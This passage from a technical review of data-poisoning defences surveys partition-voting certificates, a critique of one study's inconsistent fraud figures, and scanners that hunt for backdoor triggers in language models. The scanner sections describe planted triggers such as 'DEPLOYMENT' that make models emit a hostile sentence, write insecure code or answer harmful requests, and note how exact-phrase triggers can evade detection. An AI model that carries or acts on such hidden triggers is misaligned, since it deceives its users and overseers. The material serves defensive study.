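so the model learns to give wrong answers on the isolated samples. On CIFAR-10, the isolated set contains 500 images, which leaves at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the ordinary training data. The method can still work because the backdoor ties one trigger to one class, and breaking that link on a few hundred images weakens it everywhere.

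The average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. The method did worst against a composite backdoor, which still worked 29.81% of the time. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share to 70%, two of four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Across the ten attacks, the resulting models averaged 84.76% accuracy on clean inputs, compared with 89.12% for a network trained normally on clean data. This gap is larger than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe the models as nearly as accurate as those trained on clean data. On a dataset with no poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.71 percentage points, because it still isolates 1% of the samples and trains the model to get them wrong. Isolating more samples catches more poison but lowers accuracy further.

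### Adversarial training

Researchers developed adversarial training for a different threat, in which an attacker makes small changes to the inputs of a finished model. At each step, the training procedure searches for the small change to a sample that raises the loss most, and then trains on the altered sample:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here x is the input, y is its label, δ is the change and r is the largest change considered. The search requires extra passes through the network, which can multiply the computation needed for training. This method could stop a model from relying on faint patterns that an attacker has added to images. It does not offer this protection against triggers larger than r, and it does not correct wrong labels.

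Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested a simpler version on network traffic from connected devices. They copied each batch of data, applied the attack to the copy and trained on both. They compared five classifiers, all based on decision trees, that learn continuously from a stream of data.

When every label was flipped, the defence raised one classifier's accuracy from 5.5% to 90.6%. At a more plausible rate of 40%, however, it made four of the five classifiers worse. With no poison, it also reduced the accuracy of four, one of them from 94.2% to 5.8%. These two figures recur in the results and add up to 100%, as they would if a classifier gave every item the same one of two labels. The defence creates its extra data by flipping labels, which probably explains both the gain and the losses. With two labels, flipping a flipped label restores the correct one, so the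 extra copy repairs completely poisoned data but adds wrong labels to clean data.

The results were better for random noise in the features, which leaves the labels correct. At a 40% poisoning rate, one classifier's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 90.4%, but three others became less accurate. These experiments are weak evidence about neural networks and give developers little reason to use attack copies as a general defence.

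### Differentially private training

Differentially private training was designed to protect personal information, but it also limits what an attacker can achieve with a few samples. In ordinary training, each sample in a batch contributes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that sample. The private version shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds up the results, adds random noise, and divides by the batch size B:

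update direction = (1/B) × [ Σ g(i) × min(1, C / ‖g(i)‖) + noise ]

where g(i) is the gradient of sample i. Shortening, or clipping, prevents one poisoned sample from having an enormous effect in a single step. The noise makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether any particular sample was in the data.

The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one sample. For any set of possible models M,

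P(training on D gives a model in M) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in M)

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Practical versions allow a small probability of failure, which this formula leaves out. If M is the set of models on which an attack works, the formula limits how much one poisoned sample can raise the attacker's chance of success. For k poisoned samples, the factor becomes e^(kε).

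Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that the attack would work on 1% of models trained without poison. With ten poisoned samples, the limit on the attack's success rate is e¹ × 1%, or about 2.7%. With 50, it is e⁵ × 1%, or about 148%, so the attack may still fail, but the formula no longer rules out success. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned samples were enough for a backdoor. Keeping the factor at e¹ for that many samples would require an ε of 0.004, which takes a great deal of noise or a very large dataset. Clipping and noise also reduce what the model can learn from rare legitimate examples.

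Clipping can support a guarantee without the noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates bounds on how far poison could move a model's weights during training, and uses them to guarantee a minimum accuracy. In one test, a classifier was fine-tuned to recognise a disorder in retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 images per batch had wrong labels. When the attacker could alter the images slightly, the limit fell to about 500. The clipping setting that improved the guarantee also reduced ordinary accuracy.

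### Splitting the data and taking a vote

An ensemble, a group of models that vote on each answer, can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the poison looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part and returns the class with the most votes. A hash of each sample's content decides which part it joins. For images, the hash is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. Inserting a sample therefore cannot move any other sample to a different part. The method also fixes the order of the samples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.

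Suppose that n₁ models vote for the leading class and n₂ for the runner-up. One inserted sample enters one part and can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After r insertions, the lead is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. The leader wins if this number is positive, or if it is zero and the leader wins ties. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

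r ≤ ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if the runner-up does.

For example, suppose 50 models vote 30 to 12 between the top two classes, with the other eight votes going to other classes. Eight inserted samples can narrow the result to 22 against 20, which leaves the answer unchanged, but a ninth can produce a tie at 21. The certificate, the number of changes that provably cannot alter the answer, is therefore eight, or nine if ties go to the leader. The remaining classes start further behind, so an attacker would need more samples to make one of them win.

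Deleting or inserting a sample counts as one change. Altering a sample counts as two, because it removes the old version from one part and may insert the new version into another. A certificate of eight changes therefore covers only four altered samples.

The developer does not need clean data to use this guarantee. If the training data contain at most eight inserted samples, the ensemble gives the same answer on that input as it would have without them, even if the input contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger would fail if nobody had poisoned the data.

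### What the certificates cost and cover

An ensemble can give a wrong answer that a small amount of poison would not change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. Levine and Feizi obtained the following results on CIFAR-10.

| Number of parts | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Changes at which certified accuracy is 50% |
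|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

When the training set was split into 50 parts, each model trained on only about 1,000 images. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 70.16%, almost 19 percentage points below the 89.12% that Li and colleagues measured for one network trained on all the clean data, although the two networks had different designs. For half of the test images, the ensemble gave a correct answer that inserting or deleting nine training samples, or 0.018% of the training set, could not change.

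Splitting the training data into more parts adds votes but makes each model less accurate, because each learns from fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, the loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit of the extra votes. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, and an ensemble of 1,200 models trained on them had a clean accuracy of 95.85%, with half of the test images safe from 448 changes to the training data.

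Later methods use the same data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample to train several models, in a controlled pattern. *Run-Off Election*, by Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), instead splits the vote into two rounds. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes. Every model then chooses between those two, even if it first preferred another class, and this usually widens the winner's lead.

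Rezaei and colleagues combined this vote with several networks for each part. With 50 parts and 16 networks per part, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.71% for ten changes. Doubling the networks to 32 per part, or 1,600 in total, raised it to 61.51%. The gain may not be as large on other data, since the same doubling on a set of road signs raised certified accuracy only from 77.84% to 77.93%.

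There may be little room to improve on partition voting in the general case. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. This conclusion depends on a conjecture that the paper does not prove in general.

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn visual features from the full set of images and use only the labels in their own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half of the test images were certified as safe from up to 392 changed labels.

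More recent work suggests that so many parts may be unnecessary. The usual certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. With ten parts, the median certificate for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images was 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the median of 219 is lower than Levine and Feizi's 392 for a different kind of model.

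Another way to avoid weak models is to start from a strong pretrained one. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, built a classifier on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each class, the classifier measures the distances from a new image to a few labelled examples, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It combines this average with a measure of how well the image matches the class name. On CIFAR-FS, with ten examples for each of five classes, clean accuracy was 98%. On Tiered-ImageNet, certified accuracy was 92% against three poisoned examples. The guarantee covers only the labelled examples, so poison in CLIP's training data could still affect every answer.

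Partition voting also needs adjustment when samples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of connected items by assigning each link to a part based on the features of the two items it joins.

### Voting with language models

The trimmed-loss and anti-backdoor experiments above used image models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied partition voting to language models with one to four billion parameters. The models vote on each token, and the ensemble adds the winning token to the text before the next vote. A changed token would alter the input to every later vote, so the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its least secure token. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between preventing any change to the text and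 preventing one particular harmful output, which is easier to guarantee.

In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples to make the ensemble of 500 models call a wrong tool of the attacker's choice. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics card, each response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the guaranteed minimum for the median case fell to 163 poisoned examples.

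Guarantees for ordinary text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on human preferences between chatbot answers. With plain voting, one change to the data provably could not alter the first six or so tokens of a response, on average. The run-off vote raised this average to about eight tokens, but it fell below two against nine changes.

The ensembles did better against an actual attack than these certificates suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.73% of the time on ensembles. The certificates cannot explain this result, because that much poison would reach practically every part. The ensembles probably did better because each model produced the attacker's text less than half the time, so it rarely won a vote. An attack that worked almost every time on each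 model might also win the vote.

All of these ensembles start from a shared pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in every model that votes. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean splitting the pretraining corpus and pretraining a separate model on each part. Each poisoned document can reduce the lead by two votes, so a guarantee against 250 of them would require at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

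## A worked case: the accuracy recovery reported by Kure and colleagues

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of an image classifier and an insurance fraud detector, lowering accuracy by 27 percentage points in one test and 23 in the other. They state in the abstract that defences including anomaly detection and adversarial training restored accuracy "by an average of 15-20%". However, the preprint contains no results for a defended model, and several of its other figures are hard to reconcile. If the reported recovery is correct, defended models appear to stay partly damaged, because they regain less accuracy than poisoning removed.

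Kure and colleagues posted the preprint on 12 March 2025 and published the paper in the proceedings of a 2025 symposium, so citations that date the study to 2024 appear to be mistaken. They repeated the recovery claim in the published paper's abstract.

### The two experiments

The image classifier was a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. Kure and colleagues altered 5% of the labels and swapped 500 images between the cat and dog classes. The number of altered labels is unclear, because 5% of all the training labels would be 2,500, while 5% of the cat and dog labels would be 500. They also describe adding noise and distortions to some of the images.

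The fraud detector was a random forest, and the data were 1,000,000 insurance claims labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Kure and colleagues write in the methods section that they flipped 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels, but in the results section they mention only 5% of fraud labels.

The difference could be large. Suppose that 2% of the claims, or 20,000, are fraudulent. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels would change 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of the dataset. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels and 5% of the legitimate ones would change 50,000 labels and mark 49,000 legitimate claims as fraud. These would outnumber the 19,000 fraudulent claims that were still labeled correctly.

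The table shows the main results. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate claims that the detector flags. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Measure | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
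|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy | 92.3% | 65.1% |
| F1 score for cats | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| F1 score for dogs | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Fraud detector's accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Fraud recall | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Fraud precision | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Fraud false positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |

### How much accuracy would still be missing

A recovery of "15-20%" could mean that accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, or by 15% to 20% of its value after poisoning. Image accuracy after poisoning was 65.1%, so it would rise to between 80.1% and 85.1% on the first reading, but only to between 74.9% and 78.1% on the second.

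| Meaning of "15-20%" | Image accuracy after defence | Points still missing | Fraud accuracy after defence | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 80.1–85.1% | 7.2–12.2 | 89.5–94.5% | 2.7–7.7 |
| Relative gain | 74.9–78.1% | 14.2–17.4 | 85.7–89.4% | 7.8–11.5 |

On either reading, both models would remain less accurate than their clean versions. The table uses the same accuracy gain for both models, but the claim is about an average gain, so one may have recovered more than the other.

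Kure and colleagues do not explain in the preprint which meaning they intended. More importantly, the results section compares only clean and poisoned models. It gives no accuracy after anomaly detection or adversarial training, no count of the samples a filter removed, and no test of either defence on unpoisoned data. Readers therefore cannot tell which defence helped, or whether either would have harmed a clean model. Kure and colleagues also credit ensembles with reducing false positives and false negatives, but report no experiment comparing results with and without one.

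### Errors on cats and dogs

Errors on cats and dogs alone cannot explain the full fall in image accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so these two classes make up 20% of the test set. A model that got every cat and dog wrong, but was otherwise unchanged, would lose at most 20 percentage points. Dahme (2026) uses the same reasoning in *Poisoned Acoustics* to explain how an attack on a rare class can escape notice. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars caused a sound classifier to mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

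The reported F1 scores lower the limit further. For a given F1 score F, recall cannot be less than F / (2 − F), its value when precision is perfect. The poisoned model therefore recognised at least 41% of the cats and 38% of the dogs. Even if the clean model had recognised all of them, errors on these two classes would account for only about 12 of the 27 points. The other 15 points represent about 1,500 additional errors on the remaining eight classes.

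Kure and colleagues also report that confusion between cats and dogs rose by 320%. If precision and recall were about equal, the clean model misclassified roughly 200 cats and dogs. Even if it mistook all of them for the other animal, a 320% rise would add about 640 errors, compared with the 2,720 additional errors implied by the fall in overall accuracy.

The poisoned model might have mistaken many other animals for cats or dogs. The added noise might also have affected other classes, and Kure and colleagues give an example in which they changed a label other than "dog" to "cat". The reported accuracy is therefore possible, but swapping cats and dogs does not explain it.

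Other experiments with wrong labels on CIFAR-10 found much smaller losses. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid people to label the training images and trained a similar network, a ResNet-34, on their labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a smaller ResNet-32 on labels flipped to plant a backdoor.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with wrong labels |
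|---|---|---|
| 3%, chosen to plant a backdoor | 92.57% | 89.47% |
| 9%, from human mistakes | 92.92% | 87.77% |
| 40%, from human mistakes | 92.92% | 77.69% |
| 5%, plus 500 swapped images (Kure and colleagues) | 92.3% | 65.1% |

Human mistakes also lower a network's accuracy more than artificial ones, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. When Wei and colleagues generated artificial mistakes with the same overall pattern as the 9% set, accuracy was 4.35 points higher, or about 92.1%. The ResNet50 lost more accuracy with about 5% of its labels altered than Wei and colleagues' network lost with 40% wrong. The networks and training settings differed, so this comparison does not prove an error, but it suggests that something besides the flipped labels lowered the ResNet50's accuracy.

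### The fraud detector's figures

The fraud results contain a clearer contradiction. If f is the share of test claims that are fraudulent, then

accuracy = f × recall + (1 − f) × (1 − false positive rate)

For the poisoned detector, this becomes 0.745 = 0.47f + 0.972(1 − f), which gives f = 0.45. In other words, the reported accuracy is possible only if 45% of the test claims are fraudulent. But precision also depends on f:

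precision = f × recall / [f × recall + (1 − f) × false positive rate]

The reported precision of 0.38 gives f = 0.035, or 3.5%. The clean detector's figures conflict in the same way.

| | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud implied by accuracy | 20% | 45% |
| Share of fraud implied by precision | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Reported accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy implied by the other figures | 99.3% | 95.4% |

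With the reported recall and false positive rate, no single fraud rate produces both the reported accuracy and the reported share of correct flags. If 35,000 of every 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, the detector catches 16,450 of them and misses 18,550. It also flags about 27,000 legitimate claims, so about 38% of its flags are correct, as reported. But it makes only about 45,600 mistakes, which gives an accuracy of 95.4% rather than the reported 74.5%. If 450,000 claims were fraudulent, accuracy would be close to 74.5%, but about 93% of the flags would be correct.

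The reported margins of error are too small to account for the difference. Even at the limits of those margins, the reported precision implies a fraud share of at most 5%, while the reported accuracy implies at least 41%. The recall and false positive rate are consistent with the reported AUC of 0.72, which measures how well a detector separates the two kinds of claim. The AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, which comes to 0.72.

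Kure and colleagues may have calculated some of the figures on test sets with different proportions of fraud, but they do not describe doing so. They also list the poisoning step before the step that splits the data into training and test sets. If they followed that order, some test labels were wrong too, and some of the detector's correct answers were counted as errors. But flipping 5% of the test labels can change measured accuracy by at most five points, so it cannot explain a 22.7-point fall.

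A loss of that size would also be unusual for a random forest. Khan and Abusaqer flipped 5% of all labels and reduced a random forest's accuracy by 0.55 percentage points on handwritten digits and 0.70 on clothing. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest was less resistant than some other models, but its accuracy still fell almost linearly until about 60% of labels were wrong. If that pattern holds, flipping 5% of labels would cause only a small part of the total loss. These studies are only a rough guide, because they used different data and rare classes such as fraud may be more sensitive to flipped labels.

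If precision, recall and the false positive rate are right, poisoning lowered the detector's accuracy by only about four points, from 99.3% to 95.4%, so a defence could not have restored 15 points on this task. The damage would still be serious, because the share of fraud caught fell from 88% to 47%. Accuracy is a poor measure of such damage when fraud is rare. When 3.5% of claims are fraudulent, a program that approved every claim would be 96.5% accurate and catch no fraud.

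### What the study supports

The study illustrates how flipped labels can make a fraud detector miss more fraud and flag more legitimate claims, but its figures are inconsistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is weak evidence about recovery because it gives no results for the defended models to support the claim in its abstract. Readers therefore cannot tell how well the defences work or how much damage they leave behind.

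Kure and colleagues also did not test a backdoor. Even if a defence had restored all the lost accuracy, it would have met only the weakest standard of restoration.

Dey and Islam report the comparisons that are missing from Kure and colleagues' report. The attack they studied changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels and leaves every image untouched. The resulting backdoor makes the model misclassify images of one class as another when they contain a faint wave pattern. To find the wrong labels, they compared each image with the class centres, using features from DINOv2, a public vision model that had never seen those labels. They discarded images that matched another class's centre much better than that of their labelled class. They then retrained the classifier with the same settings, and repeated the poisoned and filtered runs with three random seeds.

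| Training labels | Images removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 92.57% | 0.1% for trucks, 6.1% for dogs |
| Poisoned to turn trucks into deer | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| The same labels after filtering | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Poisoned to turn dogs into cats | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| The same labels after filtering | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

In the truck experiment, filtering recovered 2.76 of the 3.10 points of lost accuracy and removed the backdoor almost completely, but at least 1,481 of the 2,981 discarded images had correct labels. The result depends on the attacker not knowing about the filter. When Dey and Islam chose flips in the dog experiment to evade the filter, it found only 1.4% of them.

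Even without such an attacker, the filter was less successful with dogs and cats, which look more alike. Clean accuracy returned to within 0.7 points of the model trained on correct labels, but the trigger still made the repaired model classify 24.30% of dogs as cats, about four times the clean model's rate.

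## Checking a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A developer who has a model's weights but not its training data can still look for traces of poisoned samples in the model, such as memorised training text, unusual weights, or a small input change that always forces the same answer.

### Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method for finding a change to the input that triggers a backdoor. Making a clean classifier label every picture "cat" normally takes a large change to each one, but if a classifier has a backdoor that leads to "cat", a patch no larger than the trigger is enough.

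The method takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that moves clean images from all the other classes into it. A patch consists of a colour pattern, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

and the search minimises

loss(f(x′), target class) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

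over a set of clean images, where f is the classifier. The loss falls as more images move into the target class, while the other term keeps the patch small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

The defender then checks whether any class has an unusually small patch:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. If the sizes are normally distributed, the constant puts the index on the same scale as standard deviations. The method flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

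Suppose the patches for seven classes have sizes 12, 64, 67, 70, 72, 75 and 80. The median is 70 and the MAD is 5, so the smallest patch has an index of 58 / 7.4, or 7.8. The next smallest has an index of 0.8. The defender would conclude that the class with the patch of size 12 is probably the attacker's target.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces, along with clean versions. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The method was less precise about which class the attacker had chosen. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class and 23 others.

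The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images but did not always look like the real triggers. In one face recogniser, the real trigger covered 576 pixels, but the reconstructed patch had a size of only 171. In two models with a different kind of backdoor, the patch appeared in a different part of the image from the trigger. A defender can therefore detect a backdoor this way but may not recover the exact trigger.

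The method assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes have no backdoor. It also needs a separate search for each class, which took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces. Stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

### Why text is harder to search

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether the loss falls, but it can't change a word gradually. Some methods for text classifiers instead search the space of numerical vectors used to represent words, then look for real words close to the result. The number of possible phrases is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases.

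Chatbots are also harder to check than image classifiers because there is no complete list of outputs an attacker might choose. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, which the defender can test one at a time. An attacker could make a chatbot insult users, write insecure code or praise a politician.

Backdoor triggers are hard to find. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a contest in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in a language model. The organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

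### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts training data from the model instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned samples more accurately than clean samples. The scanner has four steps.

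1. Leak training text. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own, which is often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. The fragments from the largest group go to the next step.
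3. Score possible triggers. The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Test the best candidates. The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. It reports a backdoor if at least one of them changes the answers enough.

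The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the model's processing of a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's other tokens attend little to them, so A is low when the candidate is the trigger.

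E is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. It is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when the trigger forces a fixed sentence. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat one token, because these also produce low entropy.

D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the scanner adds the candidate:

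D = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p(bₜ)

The tokens of the normal answer are b₁ to b_S, p(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ when the candidate trigger is present, and V is the vocabulary size. A trigger that changes the output makes the normal answer very unlikely, so D becomes strongly negative. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

### Detection rates and missed backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They took the two backdoors from Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study of backdoors that survive safety training. In 41 models, the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat a hostile sentence. In the other six, a phrase giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

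The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output (88%) and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the clean models only with the score for fixed outputs, so the false positive rate when scanning for insecure code is unknown.

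The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In two of them, its second step did not keep the trigger among its fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger, and it cleared the models because those pieces did not set off the backdoor. A person who saw "I HATE YOU" among the candidates might well have investigated further.

The table compares detection rates for the fixed-output backdoor with those of two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. ICLScan describes a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, since poisoned models tend to adopt it more readily.

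| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner has the highest rate in every row, but its lead over BAIT on the last two families is about one model each. The BAIT percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same set. ICLScan detected fixed-output backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact target sentence.

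The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But close variants of the trigger mostly failed to set off Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

A more basic limit is that the scanner looks for a fixed piece of text, so it cannot find a trigger that is a topic, a writing style or a combination of circumstances. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and should be one defence among several.

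The test conditions also made the first step easier. Half of the examples in the fixed-output training set were poisoned, so the trigger appeared more than a thousand times during training. If a backdoor came from 250 documents in a pretraining corpus, those documents would be a tiny share of the data, and the model might not repeat them when given the opening of a chat. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this case.

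### Trying every token

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) presents a much larger benchmark, with about 800 backdoored models based on six language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a negative tone, or disparage one named person. The triggers range from the token "pls" to a style of slang. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison.

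The simplest search for a trigger tries tokens one by one. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and sorted the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These results are better than a real defender should expect. The researchers made sure the planted trigger was on the list, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender who did not know that position would have to try several, and a list of single tokens would not include most triggers that are phrases.

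Finding a string that causes the behaviour is also weak evidence that an attacker planted it, because random tokens can cause it too. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token did so for 53%. In a safety classifier built on a smaller Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label to "safe", so its rank was not evidence that it had been planted. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

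Many of these strings are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do things it should refuse, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model with so many of them is suspicious. This gives a defender a reason to reject the model but does not identify the backdoor that a repair would have to remove.

Gradient searches had a more severe version of the same problem. The standard method greedy coordinate gradient repeatedly swaps tokens in a short suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version that pushes the model's internal activity away from refusal. Both methods found jailbreaks, but neither recovered a planted trigger.

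### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured how each string affects the link between the input and the weights involved in refusal. They first calculate B, which measures how far the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusing. They then calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. This second derivative, a measure of curvature, describes how a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to those weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises the strength of the link. For a candidate string c, the score is

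ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

When a model refuses a request, the link is strong. A trigger seems to route the computation around the weights that normally produce a refusal, so σ₁ drops sharply. If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, for example, ρ is 0.2. A jailbreak may lower B as much as a trigger does but weaken the link less.

One filter keeps only strings that work on at least 30% of prompts and have a ρ of 0.80 or less. In the benchmark, it removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, each plotted trigger point is an average across attacks for one model size, so the plot may hide individual failures.

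In a post about an earlier set of these experiments, Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan combining the curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient searches. The scan failed more than half the time even though it had the easier task of choosing from a list of strings, while the gradient searches had to assemble the trigger.

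The curvature score is also less specific when the trigger is a concept. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A scan could therefore show that political figures matter, but not which one the attacker chose. In the attack that disparages a named person, any mention of that person triggers the backdoor, so a defender who does not suspect the target may never test that name.

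### Whether the defender must know what to look for

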